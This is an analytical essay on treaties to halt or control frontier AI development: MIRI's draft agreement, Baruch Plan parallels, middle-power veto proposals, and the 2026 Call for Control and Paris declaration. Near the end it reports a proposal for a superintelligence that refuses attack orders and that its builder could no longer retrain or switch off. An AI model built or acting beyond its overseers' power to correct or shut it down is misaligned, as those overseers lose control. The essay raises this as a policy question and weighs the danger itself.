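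The draft makes this dispute more likely because it does not fix the conditions for ending the halt. MIRI suggests several, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, but leaves the details open. A power that benefited from the halt could therefore prolong it after the danger had passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, searched arms control and environmental treaties for precedents and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for safe development. That would give the two powers a date to plan around, although developers might use that time to prepare to race.

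### What other countries get

Other countries would join mainly for access to AI chips, since only members could operate large groups of them. Members would normally be allowed to sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so other countries would not have to contribute.

They would get very little say in return for joining. They could report suspected violations, request a challenge inspection and propose amendments, which the council could ignore. They would send representatives to the division of the technical body that handles restricted research, and could attend a review conference every three years. They could take part in the council's debates only if invited, and even then could not vote.

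Their obligations would be much heavier. They would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility and let American and Chinese inspectors judge their middle-sized training runs. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, could not sell one to a factory in Japan unless both Washington and Beijing agreed. The technical body would also give the two powers information about members' declared runs. Under the September draft, the agency would have kept this information to itself unless it found a violation.

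The agreement also would not protect other countries from the two powers acting together. If the United States and China decided to raise the limits, or to build superintelligence jointly, they could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Other members could then only protest or leave, and they would lose their chips if they left. They would benefit from the halt while it lasted, but would have no vote on when to end it.

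### Is a veto worth anything if the other side can leave?

Any member can withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, so that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards.

A government that wanted to leave in order to race would have no reason to follow this procedure, because it would lose the chips it needed. It would more likely keep them and break the agreement. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. They could match Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in about two months, and OpenAI alone already uses far more computing power than those chips provide. MIRI admits that a breakout could be fast while such chips exist. Decommissioning them and their supply chain might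 extend the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, but the team chose to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI.

If a country tries to build superintelligence, any other member with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions" without the council's permission. That member should normally begin with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort it could sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Countries that had left the agreement, or never joined it, could also be targets.

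A refusal does not physically stop a training run, but it changes how the refusing side may respond if the run goes ahead. Under the agreement, anyone who trains a model without authorisation and in breach of the limits is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. If the United States went ahead after China refused, China would therefore have grounds for sanctions or sabotage without having to prove what the model was for.

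The veto is useful as long as both countries prefer a mutual halt to a race. Each would then accept having a training run refused occasionally so that the other stays restrained. The veto would also help a government resist companies at home that wanted to go further, since it could point out that a violation would free the other side to race too. It is much less useful against a government that thinks it could win outright before anyone could respond. If the United States broke out in this way, China would have to choose between accepting it and attacking a nuclear-armed state. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which examines a five-year pause between the two countries, concludes that if they are equally capable, an agreement holds only if a cheater would need a sufficiently long lead for its breakout to be decisive.

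The length of the notice period also involves a trade-off, because a shorter period lets members leave sooner but gives those who remain less warning. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips and so comply mainly to protect their reputations. He argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom, and recommends four months' notice instead of twelve. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, so members could respond before an outsider that had started building one overtook them. MIRI's twelve months would give the remaining members more warning, but only if the departing state announced its plans. MIRI's team also mentions kill switches that would let each power disable the other's chips, making a refusal much harder to ignore, but left them out of the draft.

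### Objections to the plan

The most controversial part of the agreement is its ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The MIRI team agrees that banning research is normally a bad idea, but sees no alternative. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which neither power can veto, would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, saved about as much computation as two years of typical progress. Without the research ban, the two powers would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and either could refuse to.

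This is a good reason to want a research ban, but it doesn't show that one could work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) points out that governments already restrict research on biological weapons and nuclear secrets. He concedes that American courts have never clearly settled whether some of these restrictions are constitutional. He also calls verification one of the plan's "big question marks". By his count, the top AI companies employed only one or two thousand technical staff, so inspectors might be able to track them, but this would become much harder if AI systems did most of the research. OpenAI already reports early signs of AI speeding up AI development, so tracking researchers may not work for much longer.

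Critics also worry that governments could use the agreement to control their own citizens, since they would concentrate AI chips in known places, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers. The MIRI team acknowledges the danger but thinks the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys only one to ten people. The team also suggests safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and shared control between countries. But shared control would do little for a Chinese or American researcher whose own government abused its powers, because the council could not act against that government without that government's consent.

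MIRI lists the loss of the United States' technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. It argues that winning the race would be worthless because, as Scher puts it, a country that built a misaligned superintelligence would die along with everyone else. This will not persuade people who expect developers to solve alignment in time, because they see the lead as valuable and the halt as helping China. But the halt might preserve part of the lead, since American companies could keep using models far above the 10²⁴ limit while Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. China might therefore object that the agreement would freeze it in second place, with the United States able to veto any change.

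Both countries might also fear that a third would overtake them. MIRI estimates that, without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. MIRI argues elsewhere that the agreement could work even if some countries stayed out, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter their attempts to catch up. This argument is more convincing for countries that depend on imported chips than for one that could make its own.

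The biggest obstacle is that neither government wants such an agreement yet, as the MIRI team accepts. The team outlines a gradual path that would start with a joint declaration and chip tracking, after which each country would notify the other before major training runs. Limits would follow only after further negotiations. For most of that time, each side would know more about what the other was building but would have no right to refuse it.

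## The Baruch Plan and the single world laboratory

MIRI's draft gives two powers a veto, but some proposals would put the dangerous technology under a single world authority whose decisions no government could block. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946 in the Baruch Plan, and several AI proposals borrow the plan's design or name.

### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

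The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries in January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Two months later a State Department committee completed the Acheson–Lilienthal report, based on the work of a panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the report assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so an international authority would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

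The panel's plan was mainly a warning system. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the panel expected a country that seized a plant to need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries could go to war with it in the meantime. The panel left open who would decide whether to do so.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, addressed the commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He asked for swift and certain penalties for five kinds of violation, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch wanted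 an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

In the speech, Baruch did not say what majority would replace unanimity, or how the authority's own board would vote. He was clearer about protecting the United States, which would give up its bombs only after the system was working. He had also promised the Senate that there would be no agreement without the consent of Congress.

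### The Soviet reply and the commission's vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with the opposite order of steps. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and settle the details of control later. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the system with its veto intact. In July, Gromyko said it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to weaken the rule of unanimity among the great powers.

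The Soviet Union had good reason to fear majority voting, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation and expected that any international authority would "in reality, probably" be American. The United States had reasoned similarly when the powers were writing the UN Charter. Wu reports that American experts looked for a way to let the Security Council override a single great power, but dropped the idea because their government would not let others send American forces into action without its consent.

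Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the commission adopted the American plan on 30 December 1946 with ten countries in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. By then Gromyko had accepted that the inspection and control bodies could take decisions by majority "in appropriate cases", but he still insisted on a veto over punishment. Kihss overstated how close the two sides were by calling this the only major disagreement left. In a cable sent on the day of the vote, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) listed two further Soviet objections: the plan did not place the control system firmly under the Security Council, and it did not begin with a ban on the weapons.

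The Soviet Union lost nothing by abstaining, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. Baruch could not abolish that veto over atomic matters without Soviet consent. The Council sent the report back in March 1947, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the commission's talks ended that November.

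### Vetoes over development and vetoes over punishment

If dangerous work is illegal without permission, a veto over development supports the ban by letting a state stop others from building something dangerous. A veto over punishment weakens the ban because a state that has broken the rules can use it to stop others from responding.

Suppose a treaty bans large AI training runs unless every member consents. If one member starts a run after others refuse, and it has a veto over punishment, it can block any penalty, so the refusal has little force. A treaty could let every member veto training runs without letting any member veto penalties.

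Baruch's plan gave states no veto over dangerous work or over punishment. The authority would decide who could do the work, and no violator could block the response. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China both vetoes, but it partly makes up for the one over punishment by letting any member act against a violator without the council's permission.

The American delegation suggested something similar in July 1946. The UN Charter recognised a right of self-defence against armed attack, and the delegation proposed that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for one. Countries could then respond early without a Security Council vote, so a veto could not block them.

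That September, Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace argued that Baruch's demand was pointless because, if a country violated the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, even declare war. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the veto would matter little once the system had broken down, and Zaidi and Dafoe call it "strategically irrelevant". This may be slightly overstated, since a Security Council decision could have given a response legal authority and drawn in hesitant countries. But a veto would not have protected the Soviet Union from an American attack, nor would countries have become willing to fight just because it was abolished.

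### How far the veto explains the failure

The veto was probably not the main reason the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. By August 1945, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the talks "a debate in name only".

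American support was weak too. Many officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years and wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, much as the Soviet Union was.

The order of the plan's steps was a more serious obstacle than its voting rule. The first step was a survey of uranium supplies, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States kept its bombs and made more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped the process after the survey without having given up much. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, would have lost its formal veto. Wallace compared this sequence to asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the United States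 decided whether to keep playing.

The quarrel over the veto still did some damage by shifting the argument from how to control atomic energy to whether the UN's great powers had to agree, which was harder to settle. Wu suggests that the Americans missed an opportunity by not exploring the Soviet concession on majority decisions. Baruch had also told Americans that the issue was so important that he had little room to compromise. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better bargaining would have saved the plan. They think its success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or less conflict over Europe and Asia.

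They warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single case, especially when historians know much less about the Soviet side. The balance of power is also different now. Both the United States and China already build advanced AI, so neither country would be asking the other to forgo a technology that only the country making the request had. But a treaty that froze the American lead in computing power might look to China much as Baruch's plan looked to the Soviet Union.

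### Three AI proposals and their missing voting rules

Three proposals apply this idea to AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI campaigns for a treaty led by the United States and China. The activist Rufo Guerreschi founded the coalition, a group of ten non-governmental organisations, in 2024.

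| Proposal | Who sets or changes the limit | Majority needed | Who can amend the founding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | MAGIC is to lower it over time; the text names no body within it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compute-cap treaty | The treaty sets it; a future agency would adjust or lift it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Not stated | 65% of participating states, but only to ratify the charter | Not stated |

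None of the three gives any state an explicit veto, but none has a complete rule for deciding without one either.

### MAGIC

MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a certain size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same level at which MIRI's later draft bans training runs. Member governments would make cloud-computing companies block larger runs, and would check that other members did the same. The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, and try to make them provably safe before building anything more capable. If it could not, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

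Development therefore halts by default, both inside and outside the consortium. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would judge whether a model was safe enough for the next step. If the scientists decided, member governments would have no veto over development. If a council decided, its voting rule would determine whether the United States, China or a group of smaller states could stop the project. Hausenloy and colleagues say that smaller states could "meaningfully influence" AI development by joining, but they give those states no votes. They also deliberately set aside political feasibility and the rules needed to enforce the ban.

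Members would use export controls to keep AI chips, and the equipment to make them, from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. If each government could impose these controls on its own, a violator could not veto them. The threat would be weakest against countries that control important parts of the chip supply chain, and those countries are also best placed to build a rival project.

A single site revives a problem that the Acheson–Lilienthal report tried to solve. MAGIC would keep its most advanced work in one highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. If a great power seized the site, it might gain the world's best AI system and leave everyone else with nothing comparable. Several sites would reduce this danger but give thieves and spies more targets. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, mainly because independent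 teams might make faster progress on safety. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan would guard against seizure by dividing the encrypted model weights among several countries.

### The compute-cap treaty

Miotti's treaty relies on each national government to ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The members would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the limits, but the text gives no voting rule and does not clearly let them change anything. A future international agency would adjust both limits, and could lift the ban altogether if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

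That agency would not exist when the treaty began. Members would promise only to negotiate about it in good faith, so a country that disliked the emerging design could hold up the talks. The treaty would take effect once two states had ratified it, and each would have a veto until a third joined, because even a simple majority of two requires both to agree.

A separate clause also bans human-level AI and superintelligence of any size, and the draft does not say that the agency can lift this second ban. Changing it would seem to require an amendment, for which the draft has no procedure. Under general treaty law, an amendment normally binds only the countries that accept it. One country could therefore refuse to be bound by a change, but it might not be able to stop the others from relaxing the ban among themselves.

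The draft also leaves Baruch's problem of punishment largely unsolved. It lists no penalties, and members would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any sanctions against itself. Other members might still respond on their own, as Wallace argued in 1946, but the treaty doesn't specify what they could do.

### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

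The Coalition is clearer about how countries should write a treaty than about how they should run the resulting organisation. According to the funding site Manifund, the Coalition wants an agency to set and enforce global safety standards, a public laboratory to develop safe AI, and a third body for computer security. It is currently campaigning to persuade about a dozen people with influence over President Trump to support a treaty.

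Guerreschi's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* attributes the failure of the original Baruch Plan to vetoes, giving them far more weight than Zaidi and Dafoe do. His remedy is an assembly of governments modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, he says this method could avoid giving any state a veto.

Another article by Guerreschi, *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, proposes that as few as seven states begin the process and that the charter become binding once 65% of the participants ratify it, which would take five of the seven. It is unclear whether the charter would then bind the other two. The American precedent suggests it would not, because the Constitution took effect among the nine states that had ratified it, and the other four were free to stay out.

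The United States and China could join on the same terms as other countries or with somewhat more power. If that meant extra votes under the same 65% rule, a country with more than 35% of the votes could block the charter alone. With 20% each, the United States and China could block it only by voting together.

The Coalition's own strategy suggests that the United States and China each have a veto in practice, whatever the assembly's rules say. Guerreschi argues that even a perfect treaty among a hundred countries would not matter unless both of them signed it. Either could therefore defeat the plan by staying out.

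### Why a great power might refuse to be outvoted

Baruch argued that a government that breaks a rule shouldn't be able to veto its own punishment, because the rule would then bind only weak states. He was also concerned about speed, which matters even more for AI because a large cluster of chips could complete a banned training run within hours.

That speed also weakens his solution, because the training run could finish before any council met, and later penalties would not deter a government that expected the new model to protect it from them.

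The usual reply is that a state will not join a body that can outvote it on its own security. The 1946 vote showed the Soviet Union that it could expect to be outvoted, since only Poland joined it in abstaining. MIRI's switch from majority voting to consensus between the two powers is consistent with this reply. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, likewise concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit.

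Forethought notes that states gave up vetoes in the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which had narrow powers and often employed experts instead of diplomats. Gromyko made a similar distinction, conceding majority votes on inspection but not on punishment. An AI treaty might use majority votes for technical standards and inspections, and give members the right to respond to violations without a vote. This would be less ambitious than a world laboratory, but great powers would be more likely to accept it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be much more feasible than a powerful monopoly. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments created the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

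If a great power refused even that, the others would have to leave it outside or try to force it in. Some Americans favoured force in the 1940s. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. The American government never issued such a threat. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the public was tired of war, that the United States had few bombs and poor information about targets, and that an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of western Europe.

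## What governments outside the United States and China have asked for

More than twenty governments asked publicly for tighter control of frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, but none of their joint statements claims a right to stop anyone from building it. Some researchers and campaigners want these governments to go further, and argue that "middle powers", states with economic or military weight but no frontier laboratory, could win a veto if they acted together. Critics reply that these states should bargain for access to the best models instead.

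### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026, the week world leaders met at the UN General Assembly. The version published that day listed leaders or ministers from 20 states and the president of the European Commission as signatories. The list stayed open, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and Kazakhstan, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Of the eight allies that would be founding members of the "Intelsat for AGI" project, only Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands were on the first list.

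The Call makes three demands. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

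That last power is a right to be consulted. The states would meet after a model had crossed a threshold. The Call has no voting rule and does not specify who would set the thresholds or which states would attend. The developer would not have to stop during the talks, so a country that wanted development to continue could decline to agree to anything. Even MacAskill's proposed AGI Convention, which gives other countries no veto, would begin with a one-month American pause.

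The institution's other two functions might matter more. Common standards would give national regulators a test to apply to any model sold in their countries, and verification would show whether a developer had met it. National law would then provide the power to refuse a model. However, the Call proposes mandatory testing without naming anyone who could enforce it or block the release of a model that failed. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the signatories as urging "binding safety measures", which is rather stronger than the Call's wording.

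### The Security Council briefing and the American refusal

On 23 September, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The speakers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted accountable governments to shape those decisions, but his specific requests were more modest. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.

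Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for common safety tests, ways to verify commitments, and narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Any country can block an agreement that needs every country's support, so Amodei's approach would make it easier to veto a limit on AI than to veto AI development.

Bengio came closest to asking for a veto over development. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing of frontier AI, which would let whoever issued the licences refuse one. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about the gap "between a few countries and the rest of the world", and wanted wider use of open-source AI to close it. That would spread control over today's models but make a later refusal harder, because nobody can recall a model's weights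 once people around the world have copied them.

The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At the Security Council, his science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure. He offered allies a share in the benefits instead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries that form technological cliques and force others to take sides, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promoted open-source models and every country's right to choose its own technology. Neither power offered other states any say over what it builds, and either could veto a binding Security Council resolution.

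Trump objects specifically to foreign control, since his administration has freely used its own power over AI companies. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. At that point Canada had no way to stop an American company from training a model, even though the US government could stop a Canadian hospital from using one.

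Some governments are seeking alternatives. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the council that the United Kingdom would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China, both members, could block such standards. French President Emmanuel Macron wants countries to depend less on the United States and China. According to a South Korean report by 정 (2026), *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, he proposes that they pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model together. This would not give them any power over other developers' models.

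### The Paris declaration

Macron hosted a further meeting on 9 November, where governments and companies signed a joint declaration. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, so Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names more states than the first version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November |
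|---|---|---|
| States | 20 on the first list, plus the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; by 10 November also Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | None | Ten on Canada's list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI |
| New international body | UN members should explore one | None, apart from a possible "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents |
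| Who sets safety standards | Governments, and perhaps the new body | National authorities |
| Who can shut a model down | Nobody named | Its developer |

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The declaration goes further than the Call in one respect, because developers promise to install mechanisms that can shut a model down "during training and internal use" as well as after release. But the developers control these mechanisms, and no government gains the right to order their use. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The signatories also did not agree on a common limit beyond which a model would be too dangerous.

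The declaration also commits its signatories to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". For a model that OpenAI trains in Texas, the competent authority might be American, and the American government has not signed. In that case France and Canada gain nothing from this commitment. If the phrase also covers authorities in the countries where people use the model, those authorities could set conditions for its sale, but a model can be dangerous before anybody sells it.

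The second text, which came seven weeks after the first, omits the idea of an international institution that could convene states. The idea may have been dropped to get the companies to sign, or to get anything signed quickly. Either way, the governments most interested in outside control settled for less in the second text, a commitment, than they had asked for in the first, a request.

### Proposals for a collective veto

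Conjecture, an AI safety research firm, has proposed a binding agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Its members would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Without such an agreement, Conjecture argues, a middle power can only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner still respects its sovereignty.

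Members of the agreement would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside it and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, then complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense, an idea the American delegation also suggested during the Baruch talks. A country could avoid the penalties by accepting inspections like those in MIRI's draft.

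This would be a standing refusal, unlike the case-by-case approval in MIRI's plan. A superpower that wanted to cross a red line would have to persuade the bloc to move the line or accept the penalty. Setting penalties in advance avoids Baruch's problem, because members would not need to vote on punishment after a violation. They would still have to agree that a violation had happened, which is difficult if the research is secret.

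The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily pass the economic test, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India to join, or several countries as large as Brazil and Indonesia. The 20 states on the Call's first list have only about 6% of the world's population, so even if all of them joined, the agreement would still need countries with about another 14%.

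One critic of the plan objects that the United States could threaten or reward the bloc's members one at a time until enough of them left. Conjecture's side concedes the point and suggests heavy penalties for leaving, but admits that the coalition would hold only if governments were convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries' existence. The same critic expects a superpower that thinks superintelligence is two to five years away to accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive power. Conjecture's side replies that sanctions could still slow the superpower's programme and give the bloc time to prepare stronger measures. Those measures include military action against nuclear-armed states, so the plan becomes more dangerous the further the bloc takes it.

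ControlAI, which Conjecture's co-founder Gabriel Alfour helped to found, is trying to build the necessary conviction among legislators. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and credits the group with prompting two debates in the House of Lords. In Canada, ControlAI has briefed more than 120 members of parliament and senators in just over nine months. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada, whose supporters include the Bloc Québécois MPs, asks the country to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. Connor Leahy asked a committee of the House of Commons of Canada for an international agreement that would also restrict self-improving AI, and for a ban on building superintelligence in Canada.

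These are signs of interest, but a legislator's signature on a statement doesn't commit a government. Canada signed both the Call and the Paris declaration, and the United Kingdom signed only the declaration. Neither text proposes a prohibition.

### What a bloc could offer or withhold

A state without a frontier laboratory can still give a developer a reason to seek its consent if it controls something the developer wants. Suppose ten countries each provide 4% of an AI company's revenue, and a disputed training run would raise that revenue by 15%. If one country threatens to shut the company out, the company does better to go ahead and lose the 4%. If four make the threat together, the company stands to lose 16% and should give way.

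The threat works only if all four countries take part. If one keeps using the company's products while the others give them up, the threatened loss falls to 12% and the run goes ahead. This is the reason to form a bloc with penalties agreed in advance. But if the company expects the new model to double its revenue, even all ten countries together cannot stop it, because they can take away only 40%. A bloc can withhold only a limited amount, while a developer that expects to build superintelligence may see almost no limit to what it could gain. The threat is therefore more useful for securing safety conditions on the next few models than for stopping a final push to superintelligence.

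Access to a large market is probably the most practical thing a bloc could withhold, and withholding it can influence how models are developed. France has no authority over a data centre in Texas, but it could bar a company from selling any model in France that was trained without prior approval. The company would then have to choose between selling in France and training without approval. A developer that mainly wanted to use its model internally, to build the next one, would find it easier to give up the market. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require licences before both development and release and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements.

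Middle powers also supply researchers. Their governments could offer these researchers good posts at home or, more drastically, bar them from working for a developer that ignored the bloc. Both measures will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research.

Governments that host data centres have another possible source of leverage. They can attach conditions to building permits and, in an emergency, cut the power. But the United States and China already have most of the world's AI computing power, so most training can take place without data centres in other countries. A reader of a Forethought article on middle powers points out that the United Kingdom has an unusual additional source of leverage, because Google DeepMind is still a British-registered company. But if the government used this leverage to block a training run, Google might move the work to California.

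Finally, a bloc can give or withhold its approval. The United States shared control of Intelsat partly to win that approval, and Kratsios's offer to share AI with allies suggests that Washington still wants them to choose American technology. A leading country that expects to manage without allies will value their approval less.

Several middle powers also make things that chip factories cannot do without, which may be their strongest means of enforcing a refusal.

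### The argument for seeking access instead

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued against using this leverage to seek a veto. He writes on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that he doubts the conditions for preventive international governance will ever be met. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball advise middle powers to compete at using frontier AI well in their governments and economies. Leicht admits that these countries may not need the best AI for every purpose, but he writes in *Import Imperatives* that he thinks they are likely enough to need it that a responsible government should not give up access.

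The suspension of Anthropic's models in June makes this worry more concrete. A country whose hospitals, banks and army depend on an American model may suffer badly if Washington cuts off access, and it has no vote in that decision. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends that middle powers develop one or two specialised strengths and exchange them for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It thinks the most coherent course for many of them is to align deliberately with either the United States or China.

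Tom Davidson's plan for Forethought is similar but more confrontational. He thinks the United States needs its allies to beat China, so they should offer their help in exchange for access to its AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses. They could also host data centres and invest in AI companies in exchange for guarantees. Davidson thinks access might be enough to keep them economically important, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

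If access does not keep middle powers strong enough, Davidson proposes that they demand a pause. He thinks the United States might refuse, since a leader that sees little risk of losing control would give up a lot by pausing. He suggests they then ask for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would protect the middle powers without giving them a say in what the United States builds. He acknowledges that to make the promise binding, the United States would have to give up the ability to retrain the system, switch it off or build another without the restriction. A government might reasonably consider that more dangerous than the problem it was meant to solve.

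Proposals also differ on whether to bargain for access to frontier models or build an alternative. In an interview presented by Tom Reed, Leicht proposes that a group of allied democracies spend about $500 billion over four years on their own frontier models. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, recommends a cheaper first step, in which allies pool their control over key parts of the AI supply chain and use it to bargain for access.

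### How far the claim to a veto holds up

The best argument for these states' claim is that they cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy. A country can keep an unsafe car off its roads, but banning foreign AI products will not protect it if a developer elsewhere loses control of a superintelligence or the leading party uses AI to dominate others. Control over sales, which is the most that the Paris declaration might give these states, addresses neither danger. If people are entitled to a say in decisions that could destroy or subjugate them, they need it before the training run.

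This argument justifies a share in the decision more easily than a separate veto for each state. If each of nearly 200 states had a veto, any one of them could halt AI development that all the others considered safe. A joint veto, such as one held by a blocking minority of states with a set share of the world's population, would fit the argument better. Neither the Call nor the Paris declaration proposes one.

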